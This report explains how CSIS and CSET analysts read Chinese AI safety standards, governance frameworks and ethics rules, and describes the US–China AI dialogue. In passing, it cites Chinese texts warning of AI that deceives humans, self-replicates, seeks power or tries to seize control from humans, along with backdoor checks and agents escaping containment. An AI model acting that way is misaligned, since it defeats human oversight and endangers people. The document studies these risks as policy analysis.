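# CSIS and CSET on Chinese AI Safety Positions and the US–China AI Risk Dialogue

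## What are CSIS and CSET, and which US–China talks on AI have they commented on?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are policy research organizations in Washington. Both publish English translations of Chinese writing on artificial intelligence (AI), which are often the only way for people who don't read Chinese to learn what risks Chinese officials and scholars see in AI. Analysts at both have also commented on the official talks about AI risk that the United States and China agreed in 2023 to hold.

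The dangers under discussion include catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse through misuse, accident, war or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The US and China might cooperate against such dangers, since an engineered epidemic would spread across borders. Either government might also use the other's worry to get something else it wants, such as easier access to advanced computer chips. Analysts at CSIS and CSET have had to weigh both possibilities, and the centers' funding, their publishing rules and the short record of the talks all affect how to interpret the analysis.

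### CSET and its translations

CSET opened in early 2019 inside Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, with most of its money coming from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the center and filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The first director, Jason Matheny, had previously run the US intelligence community's research organization (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). A further $42 million from the same funder brought the total above $100 million for 2019 to 2025, according to CSET, which also thanked the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the Public Interest Technology University Network and Georgetown. Dewey Murdick, director at the time of the second grant, said the arrangement freed researchers from short-term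 project deliverables.

CSET's translation notes show little sign that it looks for fear of catastrophe in Chinese documents, though the heading on its founding grant might suggest that it would. In a summary of Chinese safety standards for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), CSET (2025) judged that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable.

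That summary covers translations that CSET finished by 19 December 2025. Ben Murphy manages the translation program, and anyone may request a document through a form. The summary lists five texts with their dates of Chinese publication and of translation, and the gaps vary widely. CSET translated a technical document on the basic security requirements for generative AI services about five weeks after it appeared in February 2024. A draft national standard on the same subject took more than six months. Two April 2024 drafts, on data labeling and on training data, took about nineteen months, and China had already issued the final versions by then. CSET had not found a public full text of either final version. An American commentator who relies on the translations may therefore be arguing about a draft that Chinese regulators have replaced.

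Most of the standards come from TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 also issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, with version 1.0 published in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. The titles of these documents contain the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually refers to accidents or misbehaving systems, and "security" to attackers, spies or threats to the state. A translator has to choose one word or write both, as CSET's notes often do, and the choice can make the same sentence sound like a worry about runaway machines or about subversion.

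CSET also maintains AGORA, a reference archive of laws, standards and other documents on AI governance. Unlike AGORA, CSET's translation notes contain judgments, which are the center's own because it publishes the notes under its name. The views in its signed papers and articles are those of the people who signed them.

### CSIS and its units

CSIS is older, larger and much less specialized than CSET. Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded it in 1962, also at Georgetown, and it became an independent nonprofit in 1987. It has more than 275 full-time staff, who work on defense, geopolitics, economic security and technology, and global development. General Joseph Dunford succeeded John Hamre as chief executive in 2026.

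CSIS receives money from individuals, foundations, corporations and government agencies, according to its *Financial Information*. CSIS's *Our Donors* covers gifts of $5,000 or more in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each gave $250,000 or more, according to CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government*. The last three have an obvious interest in American policy toward China. The top band in CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* includes the Carnegie Corporation, the Ford Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and the Wadhwani Foundation. Open Philanthropy, which provided most of CSET's funding, is in the lowest band, between $5,000 and $49,999. These lists do not link any gift to a particular text on AI. CSIS's *Ethics & Accountability* states that CSIS represents no outside interests and that its scholars are independent.

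For anyone who quotes CSIS, its publishing rule matters more than its donor lists. The copyright page of a paper from its nuclear program says that CSIS "does not take specific policy positions" and that all views belong solely to the authors (CSIS, 2025). "CSIS thinks the Geneva talks failed" therefore always means that a particular person at CSIS thinks so. Because CSIS has no institutional position, two of its authors may disagree about China without either contradicting it.

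The Wadhwani AI Center, which shares its name with one of those top-band donors, handles AI policy within the Economic Security and Technology Department. Aalok Mehta became its director in November 2025. He had previously held policy jobs at OpenAI and Google and completed a doctorate on US–China AI competition. When CSIS (2025) announced his appointment, it described a program concerned above all with American leadership in AI, and mentioned responsible governance "amid intensifying global competition". This focus gives the center reason to follow China closely, though mostly as a competitor.

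The center's best-known product is the AI Policy Podcast, which changed hosts in 2026. In CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, founding host Gregory Allen announced that he was leaving CSIS and introduced Mehta as his successor. The feed of CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* lists that episode on 16 April 2026 and Mehta's first as host on 28 May, with none in between. The podcast therefore released no episodes during the Beijing summit at which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new AI dialogue. Mehta's first episode covered a papal encyclical on AI and a postponed executive order. The same feed lists a conversation on 27 August 2026 between Mehta and CSET's Helen Toner about AI agents that escape containment.

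A different unit, the Project on Nuclear Issues, handles nuclear questions under its director, Heather Williams. Its work includes nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to monitor its nuclear weapons and order their use. Hersman, Brewer and Claeys's *NC3* (2020) reports on a workshop the project held at US Strategic Command on the political, informational and fiscal risks to the American system. In January 2025 the project held a public debate on how far NC3 should rely on AI, and CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) contains the transcript.

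CSIS's China specialists work partly through the Freeman Chair in China Studies, which set up the translation site Interpret: China in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, according to CSIS's *Interpret*. CSIS says the team chooses documents with help from subject experts and considers factors such as the publisher's and author's affiliations. A typical release pairs several translations with outside commentary. In April 2024, for instance, *Chinese Assessments of AI* presented comments by Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University on four texts: an academic article on ChatGPT and national security, a white paper from a research institute under the industry ministry, remarks by a vice minister of science, and the readout of a cabinet meeting. These texts differ in authority. The article,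 by a professor and a graduate student, reflects what people in China may argue in print, while the cabinet readout reflects what the government has decided to tell the public.

### Official contacts since 2023

An official dialogue is a meeting between governments. A Track II dialogue brings together scholars and former officials who cannot commit anyone, and a Track 1.5 dialogue mixes the two by adding serving officials in an unofficial capacity. Five official contacts on AI matter for the commentary from the two centers:

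- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirm the need for government talks on AI safety.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI and reach no agreement.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (the human control statement).
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to start a government dialogue on AI.
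- 25–26 September 2026: Washington and Beijing announce an AI dialogue, under different names, and Washington announces a channel for AI incidents.

Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, trace the first three. They call the results modest and consider the Lima statement the most significant advance. In one more high-level exchange between Geneva and Lima, the US national security adviser Jake Sullivan raised AI risk with Xi in Beijing in late August 2024. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the 2026 dialogue on 19 May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Zhu (2026) reported the same statement for the state newspaper China Daily in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. In September, the American name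 for the dialogue was "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement of 26 September called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune (2026) in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

The Beijing summit came eighteen months after the Lima meeting. In April 2025, Camp and Bachman found no word from the Trump administration on whether it would continue the talks. Julian Gewirtz, who had been senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, discussed what changed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview published as the Beijing summit began. He said senior officials had mocked AI safety until the AI company Anthropic briefed the government on Claude Mythos, a model with alarming cyberattack abilities. He also recalled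 that Beijing had at first given the Biden team "the cold shoulder", partly out of anger at US export controls on chips. In the same interview, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said he thought the United States was again the side pushing the subject in 2026, though he stressed that he had no inside information. If both men are right, Washington asked first each time, which gave Beijing room to ask for something in return.

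Unofficial meetings continued throughout. Camp and Bachman cite Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, which counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between Americans and Chinese from 2022 to the spring of 2024. Only two dealt specifically with the safety of the most advanced models. The longest-running dialogue, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, has produced a shared glossary of AI terms. Most participants come from foreign policy or the military, and Camp and Bachman would like to see more engineers. Both regard the meetings as preparation for official talks, or as a stopgap when those lapse, because nothing said in them binds a government.

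Even an official promise from Chinese diplomats may not bind China's military. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Communist Party, not the foreign ministry, so diplomats cannot commit it on their own authority.

### Cooperation or bargaining

An author who thinks AI endangers both countries, and who recommends talks whatever happens in other disputes, treats AI risk as grounds for cooperation. An author who values talks mainly for leverage, reputation or concessions treats it as a bargaining issue, though the same text can do both.

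One hypothetical analyst makes a cooperative case by arguing that a terrorist with a capable enough model could start an epidemic in Chicago or Chengdu, so laboratory experts from the two countries should keep meeting even when Washington tightens its chip controls. A second treats the talks as a bargaining tool, arguing that Beijing badly wants to be treated as an equal and that Washington should therefore withhold the next meeting until China stops some trade practice. The second analyst may take the epidemic risk just as seriously, but it isn't the reason for the advice. A third urges both governments to exchange warnings about an epidemic, then suggests delaying the first exchange to win a better deal on minerals. A fair summary of the third article has to report both the cooperative argument and the bargaining.

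The best-known bargain of this sort is chips for safety, a proposed exchange in which the United States would ease its chip export controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Supporters of such a trade may sincerely want the commitments, but it still counts as bargaining because it makes progress on the danger depend on a separate dispute. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) instead propose a modest exchange of technical practice on shared risks and would exclude export controls from the talks entirely. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued shortly before the September 2026 session that both governments should use it to share their worries about loss of control, even though nobody should expect a treaty.

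The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have lasted because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust", according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). An analyst can thoroughly distrust Beijing and still recommend talks, because an accident would hurt both sides. A harsh tone is therefore weak evidence that the analyst holds a bargaining view.

An analyst who reports that Beijing uses AI safety to press for chips is describing Beijing's attitude, not necessarily their own. If the analyst still recommends that Washington keep talking, the recommendation is cooperative. If the analyst recommends holding back talks until China makes concessions, the analyst is also treating dialogue as a bargaining tool. When an analyst praises dialogue but never says what should happen to it if relations sour, it is unclear which approach the analyst favors.

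## What do the Chinese AI safety documents translated by CSET require?

Most of the Chinese AI safety rules that CSET has translated govern what chatbots may tell the public in mainland China and set numerical standards for how companies must check that their chatbots comply. The central text is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document that the committee TC260 released on 29 February 2024. CSET's title has "safety" where TC260's own English title has "security". Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu AI, which have to pass the document's tests, helped to draft it, along with universities, the national computer emergency response center and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

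Nearly every requirement refers back to an appendix of 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values": incitement to subvert state power, harm to national security or the state's image, separatism, promotion of terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography, false information, and anything else the law prohibits.
- Nine kinds of discrimination, by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or any other trait.
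- Five commercial violations, including copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets and unfair competition.
- Seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation or privacy.
- Two failures in sensitive uses such as medical information or critical infrastructure: grossly inaccurate answers, and answers too unreliable to help anyone.

The first four groups, 29 risks in all, make up most of what the document calls "illegal and unhealthy information".

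### Checking and labeling the training data

A company must check every source of training data twice. Before collecting from a source, it assesses the material there, and it may not collect any if more than 5 percent contains illegal or unhealthy information. After collecting, it checks the collected data and may not train on it if more than 5 percent contains such information.

The company must also show where its data came from. Open-source data needs a license, purchased data needs a valid contract, and user input needs a record that the user agreed. The company must keep records of the data it collects itself, and it may not collect web pages whose owners prohibit automated crawling. Each language and each type of data needs several sources, and foreign data must be balanced with domestic data. The company may not use anything that China's cybersecurity rules block. It must filter the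 remaining data with keyword lists, classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories) and human spot checks. Using personal information requires the person's consent, and using sensitive personal information requires a separate consent.

The company must train, examine and, when necessary, suspend its annotators, the people who label the examples from which a model learns. No one may both label and review in the same task. TC260 distinguishes functional labeling, which teaches a model to do a job, from safety labeling, which teaches it to avoid the 31 risks. For functional labeling, the company must sample each batch, redo it if the labels are inaccurate and discard it if it contains illegal or unhealthy information. For safety labeling, at least one reviewer must approve every item.

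### Testing a model before release

To test the model itself, a company first builds a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it updates weekly, and three banks of test questions. The first bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The other two have at least 500 questions each, one with questions the model should refuse and one with questions it should answer. The pass marks are requirements, but several of these sizes are recommendations, which the document marks with "should", and missing a recommendation doesn't affect the overall result.

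| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of all 31 risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of all 31 risks |
| Model answers, checked separately by people, keywords and classifier | 1,000 questions for each method | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
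| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to release a chatbot trained on 20 million pieces of text. Its staff read 4,000 of them and find 120 with a listed risk, under the limit of 160. Software scans two million and flags 30,000, under the limit of 40,000, so the data passes. The company then asks the model 1,000 questions from the main question bank for each checking method. Human readers reject 70 answers, the keyword search 40 and the classifier 90. Each method allows up to 100, so the model also passes.

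The model does worse on the refusal tests. It refuses 276 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and it needed to refuse 285. The engineers retrain it to be more cautious, and it now refuses 291. But it has also started to decline harmless questions, 24 out of 300 when the limit is 15, so they have to adjust it again. The company can't pass by having the model refuse everything political, because the bank of questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model has to discuss these subjects without producing content that falls under the first group of risks.

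Once it has the test results, the company marks every provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. Three people sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for checking legality. The company submits the report when it files the service with the authorities. If the service fails a provision, the report concludes that it "partially" meets the requirements, and the company may argue that another measure achieves the same effect. The document doesn't specify how regulators should treat a partial result.

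After release, the company must suspend users who enter illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. It must also repeat its safety assessment after an important update.

The 90 percent mark is a weak test for rare but severe harms because it pools all 31 risks. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 concerned the promotion of terrorism, a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could get all of those wrong and still pass with about 75 other errors. Terrorism is the listed risk closest to mass casualties. The list does not include engineered pathogens, chemical weapons or systems that escape human control.

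### The clause on long-term risks

The February 2024 document does mention those dangers in one sentence of its general provisions. Providers must "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". They must also focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

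The sentence appears in only one of the four versions that CSET translated. It isn't in the earlier draft that the committee published for comment, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). Nor is it in the two later versions, which turned the technical document into a national standard: the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) and its finished text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025).

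| Version | Published in China | CSET translation | Long-term-risk clause | Status of the pass marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft technical document | 11 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 | No | Required, in draft |
| Final technical document (TC260-003) | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | Yes | Required |
| Draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | No | In an appendix "for reference" |
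| Final national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) | Issued 25 April 2025, online 30 June, in effect 1 November | 28 May 2026 | No | 90% for model answers required, the rest in an appendix "for reference" |

The February 2024 text is the only version that mentions long-term risks, and it does not require companies to show that they have addressed them. The October 2023 draft required companies to assess themselves against every provision, but the February text limited the assessment to chapters 5 through 8, and the sentence on long-term risks is in chapter 4. A company could therefore submit a complete report without mentioning deception or pathogens.

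The May 2024 draft replaced the general provisions with an overview that names cybersecurity, data security and personal information protection as the key issues currently facing generative AI services. The final standard has no such chapter, only a short introduction about "new cybersecurity risks". None of these texts explains the deletion, and CSET's short introductions to the translations mention neither the deletion nor the clause. CSET's introduction to the February 2024 version highlights a different addition, a required assessment of the supply chain for chips and software, with emphasis on whether supplies are continuous and stable. That requirement remained in the May draft but is missing from the final standard.

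Other changes loosened some requirements and tightened others. The draft national standard had already dropped the rule that a company building on someone else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model) must choose one that has been through the filing procedure. The final text adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and rules for models that run on a user's own device. Its reference appendix calls for 4,000 human-checked items for each type of data, such as text or video, while the February 2024 text called for 4,000 in total. The drafters now included DeepSeek, which wasn't listed in 2024. The final standard contains less on catastrophic risk than the technical document it replaced as the main reference.

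### Loss of control and weapons in the AI Safety Governance Framework

Four months after the clause disappeared from the draft standard, TC260 addressed the same dangers again in its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The committee released the framework on 9 September 2024 and supplied the English text itself, according to a copy distributed by a European standards project in China.

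TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), archived in CSET's AGORA, covers both weapons and loss of control. TC260 warned that AI could greatly lower the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It listed this risk alongside AI-designed cyber weapons under the misuse of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. It also described a future risk that AI might gather outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". This is the last item under "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. The framework also uses the words "loss of control" in an earlier passage on finance, energy and transport, but there they refer to systems that break down through misuse or attack.

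The framework's countermeasures for weapons are fairly concrete. Developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology out of their training data and be able to trace what their systems are used for. The framework includes almost no technical measures against the seizure of control. Its section on "ethical risks" recommends filtering data to prevent discrimination and equipping AI in key sectors with emergency controls. A more general measure would require the registration of systems above a certain computing capacity, which could cover the most powerful models, but the framework doesn't specify that capacity.

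The same catalogue treats the chip dispute as a safety problem. Among the risks to AI systems, TC260 listed "unilateral coercive measures" by "certain countries", such as technology barriers and export restrictions, that might cut off chips, software and tools. It named no country. The catalogue also lists self-replicating AI, so it is relevant to whether Beijing separates shared dangers from trade grievances.

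Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, again in Chinese and English. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from the same European project, describes technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life cycle. The larger change is growing concern about loss of control over AI and the abuse of open-source models, which Sheehan and Singer (2025) identified in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Abuse of open-source models is harder to police with the tools of version 1.0, because developers can't trace what people do with models they have downloaded.

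TC260 also added a new governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, which China Daily (2025) called a significant shift from version 1.0. The newspaper cited a commentary by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator. Wang described a "major leap" from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and wrote that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability. The CAC was probably comfortable with this reading, since it appeared on its own site, but the commentary doesn't have the status of the framework itself.

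CSET catalogued version 1.0 but did not translate it. Its AGORA entry, an "Editors' Pick", reproduces the English text without mentioning a CSET translation, whereas the entry for *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* credits CSET as the translator. CSET does not appear to have translated version 2.0 or added it to the archive. The official English versions may have made translation unnecessary. English readers therefore know the two documents in this group with the most on catastrophic risk in TC260's wording, without a CSET translator's notes.

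### Ethics review of AI research

The Basic Safety Requirements apply only to services for the public, so they don't cover a model that a laboratory never releases. A separate set of rules covers research and development. In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) issued general rules for science, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, which CSET translated in April 2025. On 7 August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and ten other bodies published a draft for AI, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. CSET's translation of the draft is dated 12 May 2026.

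Under the draft, universities, research institutes and companies are responsible for reviewing their AI work that has possible ethical risks, and those that can must set up an ethics committee. Others can hire an outside service center. The project leader submits a plan that includes the data sources, the algorithms, the expected users and an assessment of the risks from intended use, misuse and abuse. At least five committee members, including experts in AI technology, ethics and law, meet to consider the plan, and the committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for revisions or refuse. The committee may later suspend the project, which in most cases it reviews again at least once a year.

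The controllability criterion requires the committee to check that a system can withstand extreme conditions and that its users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operations. This is the closest the draft's review criteria come to addressing loss of control. The other criteria cover fairness, transparency, accountability, the competence of the researchers and whether the benefits justify the risks. None of the criteria cover self-replication or weapons.

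Riskier projects get a second review. MIIT and MOST, with other departments, list the activities for which outside experts must reconsider the committee's approval, and projects on the list are normally checked again every six months. The draft allows an exemption where another procedure, such as the filing of a generative AI service, already requires ethics compliance. A public chatbot might therefore skip the outside review, which would make the filing tests, with their 31 risks, more important.

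The government had already finished the rules when CSET's translation of the draft came out. Ten departments adopted the final trial version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), and published it on 2 April. The draft's translators noted that CSET was working on a translation of the final text. An unofficial English version is available in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which stresses that the rules combine oversight with help for companies to comply, such as review centers and standard assessment tools. In August 2026 a research arm of MIIT was preparing a center to carry out AI ethics reviews and advise companies, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026).

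CSET published the ethics draft and the final generative AI standard in May 2026. Neither has a provision on mass-casualty weapons or on AI that escapes control.

### Which texts bind companies

The binding law behind the chatbot tests is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. CSET's translators refer readers to another organization's English version. The February 2024 document was written to support the Measures. SESEC said the document sets the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Measures, and the text tells providers to submit their assessment reports when they file. The document isn't a law, but companies that have to file can hardly ignore it because it describes the report they must submit.

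The final national standard is recommended rather than mandatory, as shown by the GB/T in its number instead of a plain GB. According to a compliance guide from the company Tech Jacks Solutions, which draws this distinction, a recommended standard becomes obligatory in practice once regulators refer to it in their enforcement measures. This fits the standard's introduction, which describes the text as support for filing, registration and testing, mainly of services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. CSET's translators questioned how far the standard's stricter parts could be enforced, given the fierce competition and rapid release of models in the Chinese industry. The standard does not cancel the February 2024 document, so it is unclear whether the long-term-risk clause still applies.

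The CAC regularly updates the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework to keep its influence over AI policy, and ideas in the framework may later become standards, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The trial ethics measures, however, impose duties on companies, universities and research institutes, with MOST coordinating and MIIT and other authorities supervising, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*. The drafts, including the ethics draft and the May 2024 draft standard that CSET translated, were never binding.

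## Do CSIS and CSET read Chinese AI safety documents as concern about catastrophic risk?

CSIS and CSET mostly do not read these documents as concern about catastrophic risk. CSET reads China's generative AI standards as an effort to keep chatbots from producing material the Communist Party dislikes. The commentary CSIS published in 2024 on a set of Chinese texts is about information control, economic growth and rivalry with the United States. Analysts elsewhere have found more concern about weapons and loss of control in other documents. Some of the difference comes from the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, but much more comes from which documents each analyst chose.

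### CSET's reading of the standards

CSET's Translation Snapshot of December 2025 traces the standards to the leadership's worry about objectionable output, and treats the rules for labeling and sampling data as a way to prevent it. CSET was unsure how far companies would comply. It also thought China's standards body had become less transparent, often delaying the full text of new safety standards for months. The evidence for this is limited but consistent. The full text of the main standard on generative AI services was delayed by two months, and the texts of the two standards on data labeling and training data by more than seven.

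CSET uses "objectionable" to cover more than politically censored content. Its summary of the May 2024 draft standard lists pornography, bullying, hate speech, defamation and copyright infringement alongside criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Many governments restrict several of these.

The Snapshot and AGORA's machine-written summary both leave out the February 2024 clause on long-term risks. The omission is defensible because the clause included no test and soon disappeared, but people who read only the summaries won't learn from them that a Chinese standards committee once raised these dangers.

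### One word for safety and security

Every CSET translation of the TC260 standard since February 2024 has a note explaining why the translators wrote "safety" where the drafters' own English title has "security". The translators judged that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

That reasoning fits only part of the text. A chatbot inventing a drug dosage is an accident, but the rule about suspending users who keep entering illegal information concerns deliberate acts, and incitement to subvert state power is a matter of state security in the ordinary sense. CSET's own view that the standards are about objectionable content is also hard to reconcile with a title that suggests accident prevention. Nor did the translators always choose the same word. In their version of the Standardization Administration of China draft, a chapter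 on training data "security" opens with a subsection on data source "safety", though the Chinese word is most likely the same in both.

In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of its leadership that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, promised in the official English text to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". A reader may well conclude that China's leaders fear AI accidents and want something like an aviation regulator. But the Chinese word for "safety" can also be correctly translated as "security", which would make the same reader think of hackers stealing models, or of a state protecting itself from what chatbots tell people.

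Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Carnegie Endowment), noted that the clause comes in a subsection on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. A separate section deals with AI-generated content. He was confident that the clause did not refer to chatbot content and thought it meant large-scale threats to the public. But the clause directly follows a call for stronger cybersecurity, which leaves some room for the other meaning. The Party's later explanations did not settle its meaning. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology" for large models.

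When the context leaves the meaning unclear, Sheehan writes "safety/security". The newsletter ChinAI did the same in the title of its translation of a government institute's 2025 report, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The double form is clumsy, but it shows readers that either meaning is possible. CSET gives the same warning only in a note.

### The commentary that CSIS published

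*Chinese Assessments of AI*, the April 2024 release from Interpret: China, comes closest to a CSIS reading of Chinese AI risk documents. CSIS chose the four texts, but outside commentators Arcesati and Creemers wrote the analysis.

Arcesati found a constant tension between promoting AI and controlling its risks. She wrote that the top concerns in the industry white paper were online information and network security. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong's article on ChatGPT and national security worried her more, as a sign of where Chinese opinion was heading. Huang and Yao see American leadership in AI as a tool of hegemony, expect a world of AI "haves and have-nots", and want China to build regional organizations that share models and training data. She connected their pessimism to the American restrictions on chip sales.

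Creemers concluded that China's first priority is managing risk, particularly to the regime, and that its second is growth. He thought China's industrial strategy would make its economy compete more with Western ones and that tension was unavoidable. In his summary, Huang and Yao also fear that ChatGPT could make crime easier, find military uses nobody has yet imagined and cause mass unemployment. Neither commentator came closer than this to discussing catastrophic risk, and neither mentioned engineered pathogens or AI that people can't shut down. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, appears once, in Arcesati's account of remarks by the vice science minister Wu Zhaohui, who presented it as the start of a new industrial revolution.

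Five months earlier, Wu had represented China at the British government's AI Safety Summit, where, as Sheehan recounts, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. CSIS chose to translate his thoughts on connecting brains to computers. Arcesati and Creemers reported accurately on the material they had, but a different document about Wu's work would have given them something to say about extreme risk.

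### Carnegie's evidence of growing concern

Sheehan argued in August 2024 that concern about catastrophic risk had spread from scientists to officials. He began with a 2021 paper about AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. According to the paper, the outcome would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Its co-author Gao Wen heads a large state-backed laboratory and is the only scientist to have led the Politburo in a study session on AI. Also in 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry included human control of AI among its ethical norms, and in October 2023 Xi Jinping used nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative. That month the committee's chair, Xue Lan, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao signed a paper with Western colleagues that named human extinction as a possible result of unchecked AI.

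The weakest part of the argument is the inference that Chinese leaders share the scientists' concern. Sheehan supported it by arguing that Chinese academics fill the government's advisory bodies, while company executives dominate American debates, but he didn't treat it as proven. China had other reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration, mainly fear of being excluded from international rule-making, and he thought its leaders were at least as worried about falling behind the United States as about AI's risks.

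A year later, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework gave Sheehan and Singer better evidence. An appendix puts human control first among the principles of trustworthy AI, and the suggested countermeasures include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that the new version had brought existential risks into policy.

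Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was written mainly for a domestic audience. If it had been written to impress foreigners, it would be poor evidence of what Chinese officials believe. It does come with an official English translation and calls for international cooperation. But the regulators released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, a few days before the UN General Assembly, and took a different initiative to the UN. The first version had also quickly led to a plan for domestic standards.

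Even so, Carnegie wrote that control of politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and did not expect that to change. Carnegie and CSET therefore agree about the standards, but Carnegie sees something new in the guidance that regulators may later turn into standards.

### Censorship under the name of safety

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thought in 2025 that such findings encouraged a false sense of agreement. He named Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans. Singer had seen a surprising consensus with American developers in an AI safety pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville pointed out that ten of the seventeen also helped write the final generative AI standard.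 He inferred that "safety" has the same meaning in the pledge and the standard, and that political security comes first in both.

His most telling evidence is a set of sample test questions that a key body in drafting the standard helped create. In these questions, advocating human rights can threaten state power, Taiwan's democratization undermines national unity, and academic research or public art can be a form of "terrorism and extremism". So even the item on the standard's list closest to mass casualties, the promotion of terrorism, can cover a work of art.

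Colville also tested three Chinese chatbots. When he asked in English for exchange programs on Uyghur cultural preservation, the models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. The test was small, with only a handful of questions, but the answers were consistent with the rules.

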